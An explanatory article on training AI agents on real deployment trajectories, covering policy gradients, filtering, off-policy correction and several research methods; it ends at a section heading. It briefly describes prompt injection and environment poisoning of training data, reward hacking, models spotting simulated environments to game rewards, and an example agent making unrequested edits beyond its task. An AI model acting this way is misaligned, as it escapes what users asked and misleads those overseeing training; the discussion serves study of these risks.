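# Training AI agents on real deployment trajectories, and the risks of that loop

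## What deployment trajectories are and how training on them works

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file editor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents similarly, as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. A company that runs an agent can keep a deployment trajectory for each real task, which is a record of the request, what the agent saw, what it did and how the user responded. Some companies now train the next version of a model on these records, release that version, and collect the records it produces. This cycle is the live-use loop, and people who build and study agents disagree about how much to rely on it.

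For most of the history of machine learning by trial and error, systems stopped learning when they were released. AlphaGo, for example, learned nothing during the match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has slipped, a practice that *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls "train-then-fix". A system trained on live use can be updated much more often. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ships a new version of its coding agent Composer as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

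### One trajectory in full

Coding agents are the clearest examples because nearly everything they do leaves text behind. In *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The invented trajectory below follows that pattern, for a developer who maintains a program that calculates a lending library's fees.

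1. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test for late fees.
2. The agent runs the project's 12 tests. Eleven pass. The twelfth expects a fee of 0.50 for a book that is one day late and gets 0.00.
3. The agent opens the file `fees.py` and finds the line `if days_late > 1:`, which charges only from the second day.
4. The agent changes the line to `if days_late > 0:`. In the same edit it rewrites a neighbouring function that prints receipts, which the developer had not mentioned.
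5. The agent runs the tests again, and all 12 pass.
6. The agent reports that the fee now starts on the first day.
7. The developer looks through the changes, keeps the new comparison and restores the old receipt function. She writes nothing back and gives no rating.

In real coding sessions, developers often keep only part of an agent's edit, even when all of it passes the tests. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, more than 45% of which are terminal commands. Only 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote made it into the versions that developers saved. Developers threw out most of the rest, and the agents overwrote some of it.

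### Two ways a trajectory can change a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, which a company can test or release. (Claude Code's guide also uses the word for snapshots of a user's files, a different thing.)

Researchers describe the model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard scheme, in which the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward at each step t. The reward is a number that is higher the better things went. At step 4 of the library task, the state is everything in the record so far and the action is the edit.

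Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good trajectories. The company selects these and adjusts the model's weights so that each recorded action becomes more probable, given what came before it. Training raises the sum of log π(a_t | h_t) over all steps, where π is the policy, a_t is the action at step t and h_t is the history up to that point. The result depends heavily on which trajectories are selected. For *OffSeeker* (2026), an agent that does research on the web, the developers generated trajectories with other companies' models and kept 33,000 after removing those with failed tool calls, a broken format, a wrong answer or poor overall quality.

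The library trajectory is a poor example to imitate as it stands, because a model that copies it also copies the unwanted rewrite. A company can instead train on the user's repair. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) did this for code completion at Tencent Cloud, using the code that the user finally left in place as the training target. In the library case, the target would be a file with the new comparison and the old receipt function.

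Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a score for what the model did. Training then makes high-scoring actions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A simple reward comes from Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, which suggests code as the user types. In the version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use to explain the idea, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

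0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The policy with the highest average reward therefore shows no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

A reward for an agent is harder to write. If the company rewards passing tests, the library trajectory gets the full reward, and training makes both the correct fix and the unrequested rewriting more likely. If the reward is the share of changes that the user kept, the trajectory gets 0.5, which doesn't show which half of the changes was at fault. The company would have to score each change separately.

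Fine-tuning on selected trajectories is a crude form of reinforcement learning, because keeping a trajectory is equivalent to giving it a reward of 1, and dropping it a reward of 0. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) therefore warns that when users' choices determine which trajectories are kept, those choices set an implicit reward that the company may find difficult to control.

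Trajectories also differ by origin. On-policy data comes from the version of the model now being trained. All other data is off-policy, including last year's logs, another model's output and a file that a user corrected by hand. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) counts supervised fine-tuning as off-policy learning and reinforcement learning on fresh samples as on-policy. Off-policy data can introduce behaviour that the model would not yet produce reliably by itself, while on-policy data improves the model's behaviour in the situations it gets into. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, work on training from human preferences uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include output from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

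In the strict sense, data is on-policy only if it comes from the current version of the model, so updating the weights makes the existing data off-policy. To collect new on-policy data from real users, the company has to release the updated model.

### The signals that live use offers

Feedback is explicit when a user deliberately gives a judgement, and implicit when the company infers one from what the user does. The table shows what each signal might look like in the library task.

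| Signal | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The developer clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Explicit |
| Accepted or undone edit | She keeps the comparison and restores the receipts | Implicit |
| Follow-up complaint | She writes that the receipts now look wrong | Implicit |
| Correction | She tells the agent which format the receipts need | Implicit |
| Test result | All 12 tests pass | Neither: a program's output |
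| Abandoned session | She closes the window halfway through | Implicit |

Researchers usually class complaints and corrections as implicit feedback, even though users put them into words, because the user is trying to get the work done, not to grade the response. Companies have a reason to look for such messages because asking users directly for feedback can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Their scheme for chat logs separates praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. For coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues distinguish corrections, rejections and reports of failure. Users in their data pushed back in one of these ways after roughly 46% of prompts.

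The meaning of a message depends on the conversation around it. A follow-up can indicate a wrong answer, a missed instruction or merely a style that the user dislikes, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). Silence is even harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and counted a failure only where the developer objected in the chat. This method would miss the developer who restored her receipt function without commenting in the chat, but a company that also logs activity in the editor would detect her edit.

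An abandoned or interrupted session is the most ambiguous of these signals. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, so a rule that counts every interruption as a failure would penalise some successes.

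### The loop, stage by stage

Users, the company, and whoever writes the web pages and files the agent reads can all influence the loop, and their influence varies across its six stages.

Training on deployment trajectories starts with logging. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), GitHub lists what it may collect for training from users of its coding assistant. The list includes suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, navigation patterns and thumbs up or down. The company chooses what to record, users supply the requests and reactions, and outsiders supply much of what the agent reads. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page or file to make an agent follow someone other than its user. In environment poisoning, an attacker plants content where agents collect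 data, so that a model later trained on the resulting trajectories picks up bad behaviour.

The company then filters the records. GitHub, for example, leaves out its Business and Enterprise customers and anyone who has opted out, so users have some say through their contracts and settings. The company also de-identifies the records, which means removing names and account details that link them to a person, and it removes noise. In Echo, a second language model trims the user's final code to the piece that was useful at the moment of the request. Outsiders can affect filtering only by making planted text look ordinary enough to pass.

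Scoring turns the remaining data into rewards. Users provide the raw signal, but the company writes the rule that converts it into a number, so the company decides how much an undone edit counts relative to a passing test. The measures Cursor reports for Composer include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A web page that misleads the agent may also lower the score of an otherwise sensible trajectory.

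In the update, the company uses a large batch of scored records to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Users and outsiders can influence this step only through the data they have already supplied.

Cursor also controls the testing. It runs each new checkpoint through a set of evaluations and deploys it if it hasn't become significantly worse on any of the tasks. In their general scheme, Gazi and colleagues place human oversight in this analysis between deployments, but a five-hour cycle leaves people little time for it.

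The next round starts when the company releases the new checkpoint, perhaps to only some users at first so that it can compare versions. The tasks users give the new version then shape the next batch. If it is good at small fixes, developers may give it more of them, and the next batch will contain more small fixes. A deployed system's actions therefore change the situations it later encounters, which Behdin and colleagues treat as one reason for it to keep learning.

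### Simulations, paid demonstrations and memory

Live use is one source of training data among several. Coding models get most of their training in simulated environments, copies of a task setting where an agent can practise without touching real users or systems. A company could copy the library program, set the late-fee task a hundred times and reward every attempt that passes the tests, whereas the real developer asks only once. But the copy contains no developer, so an agent that rewrites the receipts there loses no reward unless somebody has written a test for them. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of the setting to simulate.

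In paid demonstrations, an expert writes out how a task should be done, or grades the model's attempts, knowing that the result is training data. The company chooses the expert and the instructions. Dong and colleagues object that such data is expensive to produce in quantity and limited by what the experts know. Unlike the developer, who has to maintain the code she keeps in her library, a hired expert also doesn't have to use the work afterward.

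An agent can also learn from use without changes to its weights. Claude Code, for instance, saves notes on a user's preferences and loads them at the start of later sessions. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a more elaborate memory made by their own company. After each task, the agent wrote a short rule into a shared store, which it could search during later tasks. On a set of simulated banking requests, an agent that learned only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of the same agent without memory. It reached 2.6 times the no-memory rate when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Tablan et al. argue that changing the weights instead requires training infrastructure and a new round of safety checks for every update, and can make the model lose older skills.

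For the library developer, a memory might hold a note to leave receipts alone, which she could read and delete. A change to the weights reaches everyone who uses the new checkpoint, and it leaves no such note to delete. The dispute over the live-use loop concerns changes of this second sort, and it turns on five questions:

1. Do users' reactions measure what users want, or does training on them invite reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend?
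2. Can hostile websites and users corrupt the training through the trajectories they influence?
3. Do early users stand for later ones, or will the model meet a distribution shift, a difference between the users and tasks it was trained on and those that come afterwards?
4. Have the people whose requests, code and messages fill the records agreed to this use of them?
5. Does the need for fresh data lead companies to release agents earlier than they otherwise would?

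## Methods for learning from live trajectories

Most training on deployment trajectories builds on the policy gradient, a formula for changing a model's weights so that its average reward rises. The formula requires a reward for each trajectory, and it is exact only for trajectories that the current version of the model produced. Both conditions are hard to meet in live use, because users rarely give a score and every update to the weights makes existing trajectories slightly out of date.

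### The policy gradient

Let τ be a whole trajectory, R(τ) its reward, and π(τ) the probability that it occurs when the current model does the task. The average reward is the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over all possible trajectories. There are far too many of these to add up, but a company can still estimate how the sum changes with the weights. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest. Because ∇π(τ) = π(τ)∇log π(τ), the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over trajectories that the model produces:

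∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)].

The term ∇log π(τ) is the direction that makes the trajectory τ more probable. For each trajectory in a batch, the company multiplies this direction by the reward, then moves the weights along the average. REINFORCE is the basic version of this procedure. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies REINFORCE as fully on-policy.

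Users and tools also affect how probable a trajectory is, but only the model's action probabilities depend on the weights, so ∇log π(τ) reduces to the sum of ∇log π(a_t | h_t) over the steps. A company can therefore train on sessions with real developers without modeling how developers behave.

Cursor's simplified autocomplete reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, illustrates the formula. Suppose the model shows the same kind of suggestion to ten users and four accept it. The total reward is 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the update makes such suggestions more likely. If only one user accepts, the total is −1.5 and the update makes them less likely. With only ten users, though, chance can reverse the update. Even if 40% of all users would accept the suggestion, about one batch in six will contain two acceptances or fewer, and the update will wrongly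 make such suggestions less likely. Jackson and colleagues found that training on live reactions needs large batches before it makes progress.

Many current systems replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, estimates the expected reward by running the same request several times. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Live use rarely provides several attempts at the same request. The developer in the library example asks once and sees one attempt, so a company that trains on her session has to estimate the expected reward some other way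 or do without it.

### Filtering as a reward

The policy gradient shows why keeping or dropping a trajectory amounts to a reward of 1 or 0. With N trajectories, of which the company keeps N₊, the estimate becomes

(1/N) Σ R(τ_i) ∇log π(τ_i) = (N₊/N) × (the average of ∇log π(τ) over the kept trajectories).

Supervised fine-tuning on the kept trajectories moves the weights in the direction of the average on the right, so the two methods' updates have the same direction and differ only in step size.

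*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* proves this result and applies it to models that learn from their predecessors' published output. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text from after GPT-3's release, which included GPT-3 output that users had chosen to share. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the reward implicit in users' choices about what to share could move the weights in the opposite direction to safety training, and that any bias in that reward could build up from one version to the next.

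They tested the mechanism on planning puzzles, using a program instead of users to check the plans. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. It had to rearrange stacks of blocks in Blocksworld, schedule the work of robots on Mars in Rovers, and push boxes to their goals in Sokoban. The program discarded invalid plans, and if a task had several valid plans, the researchers kept the shortest. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept plans from all rounds so far, together with the reasoning that led to them, and repeated the process. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of the whole experiment.

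| Domain | Base model | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Solved in all three runs, base model and round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 5 and 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 1 and 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 9 and 60 |

The gains came mostly from the filter. When the experimenters kept every Blocksworld trace, valid or not, the fifth version solved only 79.3 tasks. It had trained on 4,017 traces, compared with 356 for the filtered version. Later versions also found longer plans. The base model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth version's ran to 35.

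The model was trained and tested on the same 1,000 tasks, so the experiment shows that a model can build on easy successes to solve harder tasks in a fixed set, but it doesn't measure planning on new tasks. The checker never makes a mistake, whereas users keep some wrong answers and throw out some right ones. The proof covers those cases too, because it only requires that someone keeps some trajectories and drops others. Whether the model improves then depends on how well the users choose.

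Filtering discards failed trajectories, so the model learns nothing from one that broke the library's tests. But training on failures repeatedly is dangerous, because a negative reward pushes log π(τ) down without limit. An old failure can keep distorting the model long after the model has stopped producing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping failures as a simple way to avoid the collapse this can cause.

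The equivalence also weakens as the model moves away from the version that produced the data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on another model's filtered output raises only a lower bound on the average reward. The derivation uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is a trajectory's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The two sides are equal at u = 1, but at u = 10 the right side is only about 3.3, so the bound is loose.

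### Why old trajectories hurt

The policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the current model. If an older version produced the data, a company can correct for this by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, π_new(τ)/π_old(τ). The weight is above 1 if the new model is more likely than the old one to produce the trajectory. The probabilities of user and tool responses cancel, so the weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for each token, or word fragment, that the model wrote.

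Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long trajectory. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new model than under the old, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000. In a batch with one trajectory of each kind, the first counts almost 500 million times as much as the second, so it almost entirely determines the update. The correction is right on average, but *EPIC* (2026) notes that its variance can rise rapidly with trajectory length.

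The example is extreme because every token shifts in the same direction. If the 1% shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and the logarithm of the weight grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The weight is then typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 tokens and about 24 after 100,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) measured square-root growth of this kind during training. Agents' sessions are long enough for this error to matter. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactions with real applications often exceed 100,000 tokens, although only the tokens the agent writes enter the weight.

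Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its update rule, avoids the long product. It computes a separate ratio r_t for each token and clips it, so that training maximises

min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

where A_t is the advantage and ε sets the permitted range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token in a successful trajectory. Once the new model is more than 1.2 times as likely as the old one to write that token, the token stops contributing to the update. A rise from 10% to 13% is enough, since the ratio is then 1.3. In a failed trajectory, the token stops contributing when the ratio falls below 0.8. A variant with the name GSPO clips the geometric mean of the ratios over a whole response. In the 1,000-token example that mean is 1.01, where the full product is 21,000.

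Old data remains less useful than new data even with clipping. The ratio for one token corrects for the choice of that token but not for the tokens before it. According to *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), leaving out the earlier tokens makes training unstable when the data comes from a very different policy. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the ratio varies most for low-probability tokens, so clipping removes these first as the data ages. An agent may therefore learn little from an old record of a success that depended on a step it rarely takes.

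Zhang and colleagues tested what clipping contributes. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle, making two updates per batch, and removed one part of GRPO at a time. Removing the ratio as a correction factor barely changed training, but removing clipping made it unstable, so the benefit came from limiting how far each batch could move the model. They then made only one update per batch. The data was always fresh, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping never took effect. Training collapsed after some early gains.

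That collapse matters for the other way to deal with old data, which is to release new versions before the data gets old. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an autocomplete checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. A loop this fast mostly doesn't need importance weights, but it still needs some other limit on the size of each update.

Companies may also want to keep old trajectories, so that the model doesn't forget what it could do before. Corrêa and colleagues did this in their planning experiment and worked out what it implies. If a share λ of the data comes from an older version, fine-tuning acts as if each kept trajectory had a reward proportional to

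(1 − λ) + λ π_old(τ)/π_new(τ).

With λ = 0.5, a trajectory that the old version was ten times as likely to produce as the new one counts 5.5 times as much as a trajectory that both were equally likely to produce. The mixture therefore pulls the model back towards its predecessors' behaviour. This is harmless in a planning puzzle, because a valid plan stays valid, but users' reactions may change as the agent improves. A developer who accepted a clumsy fix when the agent could offer nothing better might reject the same fix a few months later.

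### Learning from what the environment returns

Even without a score, a trajectory usually contains text about what went wrong, such as error messages and test results. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, use this text to change a model's weights. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The released model works on tasks, and the company saves the trajectories.
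2. The model reads the trajectories one at a time and writes down general lessons, which it adds to a growing list.
3. The company sets up two copies of the model. The teacher has the lessons in its prompt and the student does not. The student writes a response from some point in a recorded trajectory, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.
4. The company releases the student, and its trajectories supply the next set of lessons.

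Step 3 is a form of distillation, training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's next-token probabilities from the teacher's, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is zero when they match. This gives the student guidance on every token, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole trajectory. The student only has to write a response, and nobody has to carry it out, so the company can train without access to users' files or accounts. The memory systems in the previous section also store lessons as text, but this method trains the lessons into the weights, so the prompt no longer needs them.

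The experiments used two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and left the rules out of the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player had to cross a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 7.3% of new maps before training and on 31.1% after one round of training on lessons from its own games. Lessons from a larger model's games raised its success rate to only 22.7%, which suggests that it couldn't use some of the larger model's strategies. In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model started at 7.5%. Distilling the raw trajectories left it at 7.8%, while distilling the lessons raised it to 21.4%.

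The student's score on a separate instruction-following test fell when it trained on text the teacher had written, but stayed close to its starting level when it trained on its own responses.

These games suit the method because, after every move, the program reports whether the player hit a wall, fell into a hole or reached the goal, which is nearly as informative as a reward. In the library example, the test output would yield a good lesson about late fees but wouldn't show that the developer disliked the new receipts. The method also doesn't check the lessons, so wrong ones go into the weights too.

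AgentBrew addresses a different shortage, of successful trajectories. Agents fail most hard tasks, so a company that keeps only successes has little left to train on. But a failed trajectory may contain steps that would have been right for another task. To use those steps, Lyu and colleagues remove the agent's reasoning from each trajectory, since it may describe progress that never happened, and have a language model write an instruction that fits the recorded actions and results. The agent then trains on the trajectory as if it had received that instruction from the start.

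Some steps matter more than others, and AgentBrew measures this by pointwise mutual information, which is how much one thing raises the log-probability of another. Let I be the inferred instruction. The credit for step t is

w_t = log P(I | steps 1 to t) − log P(I | steps 1 to t − 1),

where P is the probability that a reference language model gives to the instruction. A step earns credit if seeing it makes the instruction easier to guess. The credits add up exactly to the information that the whole trajectory gives about the instruction. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero, rescales the rest so that the largest in each trajectory is 2, and uses them as weights in fine-tuning.

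Suppose that in the library trajectory, the instruction has a log-probability of −40 before any step. Running the tests raises it to −34, opening `fees.py` to −25, making the edit to −10, and running the tests again to −9. The credits are the increases at each step, 6, 9, 15 and 1. The training weights are 0.8, 1.2, 2 and 0.13, so the edit counts most and the second test run counts very little.

But the edit also rewrote the receipt function, which the user hadn't requested. Since the inferred instruction describes what the agent did, it might well read "charge from the first day and rewrite the receipt function", which would make the extra change look like part of the job. The method can teach an agent how to carry out an instruction, but it doesn't account for whether the user wanted the result.

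Lyu and colleagues collected about 8,500 trajectories from three applications: GitHub, the note-taking service Notion and the database PostgreSQL. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and its average task completion rate rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes only on trajectories that a language model judges successful, reached 12.3%. On Notion, rejection sampling scored zero because the judge rejected nearly every trajectory. Training on the inferred instructions scored 14.2% on Notion, compared with 7.1% for training on the original ones.

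The differences are based on few tasks. The percentages for GitHub and Notion move in steps of about 3.6 points, which implies roughly 28 test tasks each, so the rise on Notion from 3.6% to 14.2% would mean four completed tasks instead of one. The trained model also remained well below the strongest model in the comparison, Gemini-3 Pro, which completed 57.1%.

### Learning from what users say and do

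User complaints contain information that test output and inferred instructions lack. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for complaints in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback on the last one, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, such requests made up 83% of user messages.

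Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, turns a complaint into a pair of answers. The model rewrites the answer that the user complained about, using the complaint as guidance. A reward model, which is a separate model trained to score answers, then discards rewrites that it rates below the original. Training proceeds by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For a rewrite y₊ and an original y₋, DPO maximises

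log σ(β [log π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)]).

π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β controls how sharply training separates the pair, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probabilities also depend on the conversation so far and on a short summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. In a second version of the method, which doesn't require a complaint, the model writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model scores them in light of the user's tastes, and the best and worst answers form the pair.

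Comparing training on rewrites made with and without the user's complaint shows how much the complaint helps. A language model judged the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against ChatGPT's original answers to real users' requests. Llama won 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the complaint, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it, so the complaint added 5.7 percentage points. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, it added only half a point.

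The second version's best-known result is a rise in AlpacaEval win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training with a reward model that did not use information about the users reached 77.0%. That information made a clearer difference on the users' own requests, where it improved the match to personal taste by 8.3 points.

Complaints are also unreliable training data. The rewrites improved results on users' requests by only 2.5 points without the filter, compared with 23.4 points with it. The method therefore avoids paying people to label answers but still depends on a previously trained reward model. The complaints also did not quite fit the answers in the data. Users had been objecting to ChatGPT's answers, which Jin and colleagues replaced with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. A live loop would not have this mismatch. Jin and colleagues expect such a loop to bring major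 gains, but they did not run one.

Other methods use the same messages without writing out a new answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* compares what the model originally wrote with what it would have written if it had already seen the user's reply, and trains on the difference. This resembles the teacher-student setup in Online Experiential Learning, but with one user's reply instead of a list of lessons. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses shoppers' instructions in a similar way and adds an ordinary reward for purchases.

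People's later actions can also serve as an answer key on their own. *Vela* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymised histories of what 100,000 users of a social media platform viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid. About two-thirds of each history is visible to the model, and the rest is withheld. The model then answers questions built from 91 templates, such as which products the user will buy next. If it names three products, and two are among the four the user went on to buy, it scores 2 × 2/(3 + 4) = 0.57. For questions without a single right answer, such as a request to summarise someone's interests, a language model scores the response against a list of criteria.

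Xiao and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard, had a much larger model answer each remaining question four times, and kept the best answer if it scored well enough. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 75,000 such answers raised its score on new questions of the same kind from 51.5 to 63.0. Its average on general tests of mathematics, science and other skills rose by 4.0 points.

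Much of this improvement seems to come from the larger model. In a second experiment, the 35-billion-weight model trained on 9,375 answers it had written itself. Its score rose by 2.0 points, and its general average did not rise. Training on about 4,700 of the larger model's answers had already raised the score by 7.7 points. The larger model also wrote the criteria and did much of the scoring, which could favour a student that imitates it. On a separate test that uses a fixed rule to check predictions against real purchases, the main version gained 0.2 points.

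The histories in Vela record people using a platform without an agent. A company could apply the same idea to agents by hiding the end of a session and having the model predict what the user did next. In the library session, the hidden part would contain the restored receipt function.

### What the methods need

The four methods replace the missing reward in different ways, and each needs something else in return.

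| Method | Reward | User's words | Verifier | Fresh data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | None | Not needed, but the environment must answer in text | None | Yes, from the current model in each round | Two text games |
| AgentBrew | None, credits come from a language model's probabilities | None | None | One batch, with no further collection | Benchmarks for three applications |
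| Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction | A reward model, to filter or rank answers | Complaints in one version, past conversations in both | None | Not in the experiments | Chat logs, simulated users and ten human judges |
| Vela | A score for each answer | None beyond searches and posts | Hidden later actions, plus a language model as scorer | Saved histories suffice | Benchmarks, some built from logs |

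None of the four methods has been tested in a live product. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction and Vela learned from records of real people, but those people never used the resulting models. Jin and colleagues recruited ten judges, who preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but the judges had no task of their own to finish. AgentBrew's trajectories came from an agent exploring the applications by itself, and Lyu and colleagues leave real user logs to future work.

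Tencent deployed Echo, its code-completion project, to live users. Dong and colleagues report that the share of suggestions developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Echo needs neither a reward nor an inferred task, because developers write the right answer themselves as they work. Agents that send messages or book travel are harder to train this way, since an unhappy user may complain or cancel without producing a corrected version.

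## The case for training on live use

Supporters of live training argue that a simulation leaves out the person using the agent, that prepared tasks run out or go out of date, and that real users object to behaviour that an automatic score would reward. They accept that in a simulation a company can repeat a task as often as it likes, score each attempt automatically, and lose only computing time when an attempt goes wrong.

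### What a simulation leaves out

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tries to make its simulations realistic. Each practice session runs on its own virtual computer, with the tools that customers' agents have and a private copy of the service behind them. This is meant to reduce train-test mismatch, the difference between the conditions in which a model learns and those in which people use it. A simulation must also model the person directing the agent, which Jackson and colleagues argue is harder than copying the computer. That model introduces errors, which live training avoids because real users respond to the agent.

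Real requests are also vaguer than test questions. Cursor built a test called CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median request is 390 characters long, and the solution changes 181 lines of code. In the public benchmarks that Cursor compared, the median request is 1,185 to 3,055 characters long, and the solution is 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench request, an engineer reports that a job ends in an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a separate build tool.

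Agents may also behave differently when no real user is present. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. It then tries tricks that raise its reward in the fake one, so its scores there are a less reliable guide to how it will behave with customers.

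CursorBench suggests a partial remedy, which is for a company to copy real requests into a simulation and let an agent attempt them there many times. That makes the tasks realistic, but someone still has to guess how the user would have reacted to each attempt.

### Tasks that get harder as the agent improves

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue more broadly for training on experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They contend that AI systems are running out of human-written data that can still improve them, and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. They also argue that any fixed method of producing practice tasks soon yields tasks that are too easy, whereas experience changes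 as the agent gets stronger. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes an agent that came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Live use provides new tasks without this work, and users tend to ask more of agents as they improve. Cursor updates CursorBench to follow what developers do, and tasks in the third version involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first.

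Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. If an expert grades a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on how the cake tasted to someone who baked it. Users could also guide which signals are used. If a user asks for help with fitness, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction could adjust how much each one counts.

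AlphaProof supports training on live use only indirectly. It had no users, and a proof checker is itself a kind of simulated environment, so the example favours experience over imitation but doesn't show that the experience must come from customers. The argument for customers is stronger where the outcome depends on a person, as with the taste of a cake or the library developer's wish to keep her old receipts.

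Having many tasks also doesn't guarantee much information about each one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer's training, told Sequoia Capital that a simulation can run 16 or even 128 attempts at the same request, while a user provides one. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, developers know that the task is easy for the model and that the two failures deserve attention. With a single success, they can't tell whether the model usually succeeds at the task or got lucky.

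### Models that go out of date

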